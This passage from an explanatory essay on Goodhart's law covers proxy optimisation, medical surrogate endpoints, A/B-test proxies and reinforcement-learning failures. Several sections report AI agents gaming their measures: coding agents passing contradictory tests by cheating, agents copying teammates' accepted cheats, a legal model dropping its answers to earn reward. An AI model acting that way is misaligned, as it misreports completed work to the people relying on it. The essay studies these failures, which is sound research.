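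Whether the goal rises or falls depends on where the system starts. If it had started with c = 0.2, the same optimisation would have raised the goal to 0.32. The goal falls only if the system starts with less than three times as much wording as content.

The same model can also produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose c² + w² can be at most 1, and the system starts with spare capacity, at c = 0.5 and w = 0. At each step it moves in the direction that raises M fastest. While it has spare capacity, it increases both kinds of effort. Once it reaches the limit, it can raise M only by shifting effort from content to wording.

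| Stage | c (the goal) | w | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reaches the limit | 0.73 | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| Optimum | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 |

The goal rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then drops to 0.32, although the effects of content and wording on the proxy stay the same throughout. A bypass and a limited budget can therefore produce a curve shaped like Gao and colleagues', so such a curve does not by itself show that the relation between features and goal changed.

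Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report what looks like a real case. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on citations, legal jargon and length. They capped replies at 256 tokens and prompted the model to put its answer at the end. The average reply grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and the answer line was often missing. On 320 test questions, the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent, and accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent before training, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

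Without the length limit, the model could have added "Answer: Yes" to a long reply without losing any reward. With the limit, every token of the answer replaces text that earns reward. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, which they could check by testing it with a higher limit.

The size of this fall depends on how one scores a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong. Sahoo and Shenk also used a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their test results imply an average of about 0.10 on that scale before training and 0.03 afterwards, so the model was barely useful before training and slightly less so afterwards. Training therefore made the model much worse for a client who needs an answer, but made little difference for one who would be harmed by a wrong answer.

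Competition for effort is probably common. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities those measurements omit. A safeguard can also create this kind of competition. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits the reward and how severely. If training caps the KL divergence, more severe exploits leave less room for quality or for frequent exploits. Once the exploits earn a high enough reward, the AI loses less reward by giving up quality than by exploiting less often.

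Finally, the relation between the correlate and the goal may change, as when clearing more cars off an uncongested road raises speed but lowers throughput. This is the extremal explanation that Gao and colleagues favour. But in their length example, if longer answers merely stop getting better beyond some length, quality levels off. It falls only if very long answers are worse, as they are for a user who wanted a short one. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this problem in other experiments. So under both accounts, a broken correlation alone predicts only that quality will stop improving, and a decline needs some further explanation.

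### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Garrabrant's selection test can help separate the accounts. Best-of-n selects among replies the model has already written, while reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. If the failure is causal, it should be milder or absent under best-of-n.

Best-of-n fails too. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall under both methods. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Dubois and colleagues that, with 25 per cent noise in the preference labels, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 draws.

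The methods do differ somewhat, in that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, as a causal account would predict, but it then reached a higher peak gold score, which such an account would not predict. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the failure in their experiment was not mainly causal.

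However, the two methods may be too similar for the test to work. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best possible result of reinforcement learning under a limit on KL divergence is a reweighted version of the original model:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(s × reward)

where s is larger when the limit is looser. Ideal reinforcement learning of this kind makes high-scoring replies more common but cannot produce a reply that the original model would never have written. Yang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n approaches the same result for long replies, on the assumptions that the model picks each token independently and that the reward adds up token by token. Real language models violate the first assumption, but *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result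 to models in which earlier tokens affect later ones.

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's replies are ordinary and score 0 on both the proxy and the goal. Another 9 per cent are good and score 2 on both. The last 1 per cent are slick: they impress the raters but mislead the user, so they score 3 on the proxy and −2 on the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal in the original model is about 0.68.

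| Method | Average proxy | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Best of 20 | 1.94 | 1.03 |
| Best of 100 | 2.63 | −0.54 |
| Reweighting, s = 1 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| Reweighting, s = 3 | 2.67 | −0.76 |

Both methods help at first and do harm later. By Garrabrant's test the failure is not causal, since choosing among finished replies is enough to produce it. But the slick replies score well because their wording impresses raters even though the content isn't right. The model had already bypassed correctness when it wrote such a reply, and best-of-n only selected it. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) also treats training on human feedback as reweighting and finds that it can amplify the errors of a learned reward that doesn't match true quality.

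Real reinforcement learning does not reach the ideal solution, so it may still differ from selection in ways that matter. The two methods are hard to compare over the same range of KL divergence, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning. Matching a divergence of 50 with best-of-n would take about 10²² draws per question. Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-n and reweighting follow the same law, but they reweighted the same 8,192 sampled replies per prompt, so both methods were forms of selection. They left training the model to future work.

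The test might be more informative for an agent that acts over many steps and can create situations that rarely arose before training, such as cars parked permanently on a ramp. For single replies to a fixed question, selecting and intervening are too similar for the distinction to be of much use.

### Harm from heavy tails

Some mathematical results that make no reference to causes show that optimizing a proxy can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the proxy's error. What happens to G among the cases with the highest M depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. Normal errors have a light tail, while power-law errors have a heavy one because the chance of an error above x falls only as a power of x.

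In these three cases the error is independent of the goal:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |

To reach M = 100, a case with G = 1 needs an error of 99 and a case with G = 0 needs an error of 100. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, so these two errors are almost equally likely, and a higher G hardly helps a case reach M = 100. The cases with the highest M therefore have extreme errors and about average G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with errors like these, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99.

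Independent error can undo the benefit of selection, but it cannot push the average G below its starting point, because a case with a higher G always has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold on M as a case with a lower G. The same argument applies to best-of-n and reweighting. The stopped cars and the legal model both ended up worse than they started, so independent error is unlikely to explain either, even if it is heavy-tailed.

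If the error depends on the goal, selection alone can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of G, but a heavier tail where G is worse. As selection pushes M higher, the average value of G falls towards minus infinity, because the most extreme errors come from the cases with the worst G, and those cases eventually dominate the highest values of M.

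Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence is not always harmful. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for high M keeps raising G, whatever the correlation between them. They contrast this with an exponentially distributed goal, whose lowest possible value is 0, and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. For a high threshold m, the average goal among cases with M above m is approximately

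(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and b = 4, proxy and goal have a correlation of about 0.65 and the goal averages 1. Among cases with M above 100, it averages about one millionth.

Surprisingly, the goal shrinks faster when the error's tail is lighter. With b = 5, the goal's average above the same threshold is about one hundred-millionth. In this construction, a lighter tail means that only cases with an even smaller goal can produce such a large error. But cases above the threshold are also rarer, about one in a hundred million when b = 5 compared with one in a million when b = 4, so only a very powerful search would find them.

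El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a more concrete example, a simulated system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer underestimates this drift and, from 100,000 settings, picks the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. Predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the settings, but the chosen setting scores 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available setting scores 56,539. The designer only chose among existing settings, so the selection test would again rule out causal Goodhart, even though the failure comes from a mistake about how recommendations affect the user.

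Heavy tails may not be the problem in today's reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open ones mostly looked light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the goal keeps rising as training loosens the KL penalty. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores, unless their proxies had heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depended on the goal, so that the replies the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They leave open why, but one possible reason is competition for effort. A reply that fills its 256 tokens with citations and jargon earns too high a score and leaves no room for an answer.

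## How often does moving a correlate fail to move the outcome?

Finding out how often correlates fail requires experiments that change a correlate on purpose and then measure the outcome, because mathematical models can only show how a correlate might fail. Medical researchers have run such experiments for decades, online companies run thousands a year, and people who test AI coding agents have recently started running them.

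### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that is used in place of the outcome patients care about. It can take years to learn whether a drug prevents strokes, but only weeks to learn whether it lowers blood pressure.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out the main condition formally. Slightly simplified, it is

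λ(T | S, Z) = λ(T | S)

where λ is the risk of the outcome T, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the drug and those on placebo must face the same risk. If the drug also damages the liver, say, and this affects T, the equation fails.

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists four conditions that researchers check in practice. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and outcome must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must lose statistical significance once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate. A small trial can meet the last condition because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* nevertheless calls this condition, taken literally,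 "very high, and probably unrealistic", because few surrogates mediate a treatment's entire effect.

Prentice's standard applies to a surrogate and a treatment together, so a marker may meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* points out. The same is true of rewards. For example, whether average speed is a good proxy depends on what the controller can do to the traffic.

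In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew causal diagrams of the ways a surrogate can fail:

| What the diagram shows | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The disease affects the surrogate and the outcome separately | The surrogate improves and the outcome doesn't |
| The disease affects the outcome by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate | The outcome improves less than the surrogate suggests |
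| The treatment works by a path that skips the surrogate | The surrogate misses a real benefit |
| The treatment also affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease | The outcome gets worse even though the surrogate improves |

Causal Goodhart in its pure form is the case where the disease affects the surrogate and the outcome separately.

### Two drugs that improved the surrogate

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die of heart disease. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether this saved lives.

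The researchers first tried up to three drugs on each patient and continued only with patients whose extra beats one of them suppressed, about three quarters of those recruited. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 1,498 patients took part in the comparison of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 would have died, so the drugs seem to have caused about 37 deaths.

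This evidence is unusually clean because the drugs had already suppressed the correlate, minor rhythm disturbances, in every patient who entered the comparison. The risk of death from an abnormal rhythm was still 3.6 times as high on the drugs, which apparently provoked fatal disturbances. The result concerns particular drugs in high-risk patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against generalising from this group to everyone with heart disease.

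People with less heart disease tend to have higher HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and the drug torcetrapib raises it. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007), Barter, Caulfield and colleagues gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1 per cent in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But that group's rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25 per cent higher than the statin-only group's, and its death rate was 58 per cent higher. The researchers stopped the trial early.

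Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood. Among patients on the drug, those with larger disturbances were more likely to die, which suggests that a side effect caused the harm. However, Barter and colleagues could not rule out that the mechanism which raises HDL was itself harmful. The trial shows that a very large rise in HDL did not protect these patients enough to offset whatever harm the drug did, but it doesn't show that HDL has no effect on heart disease.

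### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. It gives the heart-rhythm drugs as an example and says that the usual ways of validating a surrogate do not fully rule out the paradox.

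Improving a surrogate can fail to improve the outcome, most obviously because the treatment has a harmful side effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that in cancer trials, if a drug's toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate still predicts a larger improvement in survival. But if toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, improving the surrogate further may not improve survival. The second case is more worrying for a reward, because optimizing the proxy harder then also does more harm.

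The paradox can occur even when the surrogate is a cause of the outcome and the treatment has no side effects. Suppose a higher level of a blood marker protects 20 of 80 patients and makes no difference to survival in the other 60. Across all 80, patients with higher levels live longer. If a drug raises the marker by one point in the 60 and lowers it by one point in the 20, the average level rises by half a point but survival gets worse. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for the average number of sources it checks could add checks on easy questions and drop them on hard ones.

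### Successes in medicine

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often surrogates fail. Some surrogates do well. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation* concludes that relapses in the first year are a full surrogate for lasting disability at two years in patients taking natalizumab for multiple sclerosis. In a randomised trial of treatment for a cancer of the upper throat, *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* found that progression-free survival at two or three years met Prentice's criteria as a surrogate for overall survival at five years.

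Progression-free survival contains part of the outcome, because a patient who dies no longer counts as progression-free. A relapse of multiple sclerosis is an episode of the disease itself and may leave damage behind. Both measures are more than correlates of the outcome, so these cases are weak evidence that raising a mere correlate is safe.

### Two correlations in online experiments

Online platforms can study the question on a larger scale. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to some randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. The outcome it cares about most, the "north star", may be whether people still use the service in a year. Few tests last that long, so companies judge most changes by a proxy they can measure sooner, such as clicks.

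A proxy can correlate with the north star across users or across experiments, and the two correlations are easy to confuse. Users who click more may also buy more because they are keener customers, whether or not changes that raise clicks also raise purchases. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changes that make a page more like clickbait, which raise clicks and reduce purchases even though the two may go together among users. Only the correlation across experiments shows what happens when somebody moves the proxy.

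Past experiments don't reveal that correlation directly, because chance contaminates the results. If one group happens to contain slightly keener customers, both its clicks and its purchases will be higher even when the change did nothing. With two metrics measured on the same users,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Sampling errors in the proxy and the outcome are correlated because the two metrics are correlated across users. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with invented data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, so the proxy looks far better than it is. Bibaut and colleagues found the same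 distortion in Netflix's data. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50 per cent steeper than with 15 million.

Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star. That equals

correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

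A study of 307 experiments on a recommendation system tested three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. Their quality scores were 0.17, 0.26 and 0.03, and a weighted combination scored 0.30. The metric at 0.03 produced statistically significant results more often than the one at 0.17, so it probably scored low mainly because its effects did not match the effects on the outcome, rather than because of noise.

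If effects are normally distributed around zero, a proxy of quality ρ has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is about 60 per cent for the combination and 51 per cent for the worst metric, which is hardly better than chance. These figures understate how well the proxies work in practice, because they include tiny effects whose sign hardly matters, and companies normally act only on clear results.

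### How often the long-term effect reverses

People who run such experiments are more optimistic. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change's long-term effect seldom has the opposite sign to its short-term effect. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction, but found none.

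*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also found good results at Netflix, where conclusions from predictions based on 14 days of data agreed with those from results at 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. But the early data identified only 79 or 65 per cent (the paper reports two figures) of the changes that looked worth launching at 63 days, so much of the agreement presumably came from tests where neither measurement showed a benefit. The proxy was also an early measurement of the outcome itself, which makes this an easier test than predicting purchases from clicks.

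The reversals the experts did know of mostly involved changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing experiments. For example, Facebook turned off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, mainly affecting clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more posts and adverts appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube did roughly the opposite, demoting videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

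In both cases the platform raised or lowered short-term engagement by changing how tempting the content was, and long-term use moved in the opposite direction. Rewarding a chatbot for immediate approval might have a similar effect. Participants thought published work overstates how often such reversals happen, because reversals are interesting. There is also a bias in the other direction, because teams usually stop an experiment early if it does obvious harm and so never learn its long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

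These figures don't include cases where the correlate moves but the outcome stays the same, such as when a change permanently raises clicks without affecting purchases. No sign reverses in these cases, so they may not be rare even if reversals are.

*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) offers evidence that correlations across users are more useful than Bibaut and colleagues' clickbait example suggests. Provenzano, who works at the retailer Zalando, used 262 experiments to rank 69 candidate proxies for a north star metric, the main outcome of interest. The study measured each experiment's effect on the proxy in one half of the customers and its effect on the north star in the other half, so that random variation in the same customers could not make the two effects agree. Proxies that correlated more strongly with the north star across customers also tended to match it more closely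 in their experimental effects, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

So a designer choosing among proxies may do well to start with the one that correlates best. But the 0.65 measures how similar two rankings are, not how often moving a proxy moved the north star, and Provenzano stresses that a correlation across customers does not show that changing one metric changes the other. The data were also limited. Only about a tenth of the variation in the north star's measured effects was real rather than noise, and for a typical proxy the 262 experiments carried as much information as about ten equally informative ones.

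### Coding tests

Software developers write tests to check that a program does what they want. Correct code normally makes the tests pass (G → M), but a coding agent can also pass them by other means. On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell from the score alone which happened.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the honest route. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of short programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and one of bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification. A correct program must therefore fail, and every pass is a case in which the measure was reached without the goal. These were the rates for GPT-5, then the strongest model they tested:

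| Tasks | Alteration to the tests | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | One wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Contradictory tests | Loose | 92% |
| Short problems | Contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
| Real software | One wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| Real software | Contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| Real software | Contradictory tests | Looser | 66% |
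| Real software | Contradictory tests | Strict, with an option to stop and report the problem | 9% |

The same model cheated on between 1 and 92 per cent of tasks, depending on the work and the instructions, so no single figure describes how often code passes the tests without being correct. More capable models generally cheated more on the real-software tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

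These rates also measure only how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass. On a solvable task, writing correct code may be easier than cheating, in which case test results and progress toward the goal can improve together.

Current rates on ordinary tasks are much lower for the best models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

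The differences among current models are more informative than the fall from GPT-5's 76 per cent to 0.8 per cent, which doesn't measure progress because the tasks differ and ImpossibleBench allowed no honest success. The current models faced the same 25 scenarios, so they had much the same opportunity to cheat, but some cheated more than fifty times as often as others. How often an agent moves the measure without advancing the goal therefore depends heavily on how its developers trained it, as well as on whether a bypass exists.

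How often this happens also depends on what other agents are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. A low rate of cheating when an agent works alone may therefore not predict its rate in a team.

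### From drugs and websites to trained systems

People devised the interventions behind the medical and online results for reasons other than finding the easiest way to raise a number. Chemists developed torcetrapib, for example, to act on a known mechanism. In CAST, doctors did search, trying drugs until one suppressed the extra beats, but they had only three to choose from, whereas a system in training may try many thousands of behaviours.

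This difference can turn a rare failure into a common one. In the earlier best-of-n example, slick replies that misled the user made up 1 per cent of the model's output, but the highest-scoring of 100 replies would be one of these 63 per cent of the time. So reversals could be frequent among the changes a strong optimiser selects, even if the experts are right that they are rare among ordinary website changes.

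Whether the outcome moves with the correlate also depends on the size of the change. Most A/B tests alter a product slightly, and the Facebook experiment moved activity by less than 1 per cent after a month. In the traffic simulator, speed and commute time improved together as long as a penalty kept the policy close to human driving. Good results from small changes give little assurance about a policy that is free to make much larger ones.

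Side effects carry over less directly, because a drug's side effects depend on its chemistry, and their frequency can't be used to estimate how often a traffic controller will strand drivers on a ramp. But the lesson that a surrogate is valid only for a given kind of intervention carries over. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that a proxy learned from one class of experiments can mislead in another, and one described what they called metric gaming. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more people back after 7 days also did so after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. The 7-day figure would go up, but the reason it used to predict the 60-day figure would be gone. A system rewarded for 7-day returns could find this trick by trial and error, without a person having to think of it.

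## Whose causal mistake is it: the designer's or the agent's?

If a team rewarded 7-day returns and its system learned to send notifications every seven days, the system would be right about what raises its reward, and the mistake would be the team's. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that reward hacking often involves an agent optimising the objective exactly as specified. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality in the hope of raising productivity, which sounds plausible but has not worked in practice. Staff who turn up on time to earn the bonus have correctly understood what the scheme rewards.

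But an agent can also confuse correlation with causation, even when its reward is exactly what the designer wants.

### The dog and the barometer

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small problem to test whether standard learning algorithms make this error. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. High air pressure brings sun 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90 per cent of the time. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90 per cent of the time. At each step it can wait, leave with its coat, leave without it, or press a button that sets the next barometer reading to high. The button doesn't affect the pressure or the weather.

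The dog earns 8 points for a walk in the sun without a coat and 4 for a walk in the rain with one. It loses 8 for the wrong choice about the coat and 1 for waiting or pressing. The reward is therefore the goal itself. The dog earns nothing for a high reading, which is only a correlate of sun.

In the first experiment, the pressure is equally likely to be high or low at each step, whatever it was before. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82 per cent, and leaving without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. If the dog produced the high reading by pressing the button, the chance of sun is 50 per cent and the average is zero.

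Ashton trained two algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the pressure visible and ten times each with it hidden. DQN estimates the value of each action in each situation and learns from stored experience. A2C improves its current strategy using only the experience that strategy produces.

| Algorithm | Pressure | Strategy after training | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Visible | Wait for high pressure, then leave without a coat (10 of 10 runs) | 5.39 |
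| A2C | Visible | The same in 7 runs; in 3, take the coat or not according to the barometer | 4.80 |
| DQN | Hidden | Press the button after a low reading, leave without a coat after a high one (10 of 10) | 2.05 |
| A2C | Hidden | Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat (10 of 10) | 4.15 |

The hidden-pressure scores are close to what one would calculate by hand. Half the time the first reading is high, which is worth 5.12 points. Otherwise the button-pressing dog loses 1 point and then earns nothing on average, so its average score is (5.12 − 1)/2 = 2.06. If it had taken the coat instead whenever the reading was low, it would have averaged 3.48.

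In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one step to the next 75 per cent of the time, so a low reading was also evidence of bad weather a little later. In eight of the ten runs, DQN still pressed the button after a low reading. In the other two, it pressed unless the barometer reading and the current weather were both good. Its mean reward fell to 0.87, while A2C found the best strategy in every run and averaged 3.58.

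This is causal Goodhart in which the agent makes the mistake, and Ashton classifies it as metric manipulation. High readings usually precede sun, and DQN behaves as if producing a high reading would cause sun.

Ashton suggests that DQN fails because its memory does not record whether the dog pressed the button before a high reading, so it gives genuine and faked readings the same average value. Pressing then looks better than waiting, because it always produces a high reading and waiting does so only half the time. A2C learns only from its current strategy, so if the dog never presses the button, it learns only from genuine readings.

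Ashton did not test this explanation, and it may be incomplete. Once the dog presses after every low reading, half of its high readings are fake, and leaving without a coat on a high reading earns 2.56 on average. Subtracting the penalty for pressing leaves 1.56, less than the average of 1.84 for taking the coat after a low reading. An algorithm that averaged its recent experience correctly should have switched to the coat. The algorithms also differ in how they evaluate a press, which could matter more. DQN uses the estimated value of the reading that follows, whereas A2C, with its usual settings, can use how the walk turned out.

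The problem is also deliberately hard for the learner. Ashton points out that showing the dog its past readings and actions might solve it, that methods for hidden variables exist, and that A2C's success could be an artefact of this environment. The experiment shows that a common algorithm can make the error, but it doesn't measure how often algorithms do so in practice. Ashton gives only one possible example from other research, an agent that learned its own model of the computer game Doom and sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game.

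### Telling a bad learner from a bad reward

One can tell whether the reward or the learner is at fault by checking whether the best possible strategy for earning the reward achieves the goal. If it does, the learner is at fault. In the dog's case, the best strategy never involves touching the button.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) applied this check to a harder case. Agents in a grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, they could earn up to 0.75 points per episode by relieving three simulated needs. Some agents also had an action that reset the needs directly. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, solved the task in 2 of 80 runs when they had this action and in 71 of 80 when they didn't.

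The reward did not favour giving up on the task. Metoyer proved that an agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75 points, however it uses the reset. On each of 200 layouts, at least one strategy that finished the task earned 1.46 points or more, but the agents failed to find such a strategy. PPO, like A2C, learns from its current strategy, so learning this way does not guarantee protection against this failure.

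It isn't clear that these agents mistook anything for a cause, since a learner can fail without having a wrong causal model. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would. The fix also didn't require deciding whose mistake it was. In the setting where Metoyer tried it, subtracting 0.1 points for each reset restored the task in all 20 runs, although the original reward already favoured finishing.

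The evidence suggests that the stopped cars were the designer's mistake. We can see this without computing the best policy for average speed, because the larger networks earned more of the speed reward while commutes got longer. If the reward had been sound and the small networks had been confused about how to earn it, better learners should have shortened commutes.

### Treating one's own words as evidence

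Confident wrong answers are harder to attribute, because a mistake by the model could produce them even if raters didn't prefer confident answers. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the chosen box always contains the prize.

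Now let the model choose, without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of success, although its real chance is one half:

P(prize | box chosen) = 1

P(prize | do(choose box)) = 1/2

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, even though the prize's location didn't cause that choice. DQN makes a similar mistake about the barometer when it treats something the agent produced as evidence of its usual cause.

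A chatbot might go wrong in the same way. Most people who write down the date of a battle have looked it up, so a date in a text is evidence that the writer knew it. A model that has guessed "1848" could treat its own guess as such evidence and continue in the tone of someone who knows. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its own false statement about the menu. They derive the error mathematically but don't measure how often real chatbots make it. Using raters who are indifferent to tone would not remove the error where it occurs. Ortega and colleagues propose making the model treat its own outputs as interventions, and they show that suitable training signals can achieve this.

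### The cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the same act differently depending on who does it. A teacher who changes grades in the register commits metric manipulation, but according to a footnote, this assumes the teacher is the regulator, the party whose goal is at stake. If the teacher works for a school board that pays for good grades, the same change is a cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as adversarial Goodhart.

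In a cobra effect the regulator changes what the agent wants, usually with an incentive:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The agent then finds another cause of the metric, Y, that the regulator had not observed or that had never varied, and changes it. In the story from colonial India, the metric is the number of dead cobras that people hand in, and Y is the number they breed. Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly call this a form of causal Goodhart that works by metric manipulation. They also allow for a non-causal version, in which the agent's efforts only make a regressional or extremal failure worse.

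The stopped cars fit this description well. Y is the number of cars parked on the ramp, which is normally zero. For the chatbot, Y is the wording, which had always varied but the designer did not take into account.

Calling either system an adversary is awkward. A traffic policy has no aims before training, unlike cobra breeders, who had their own before anyone offered a bounty. In the formula, the policy's old goal is therefore zero and its new goal is just the metric. One could equally regard the policy as the designer's tool. In that case, the regulator has acted through the tool, and the failure is plainly causal.

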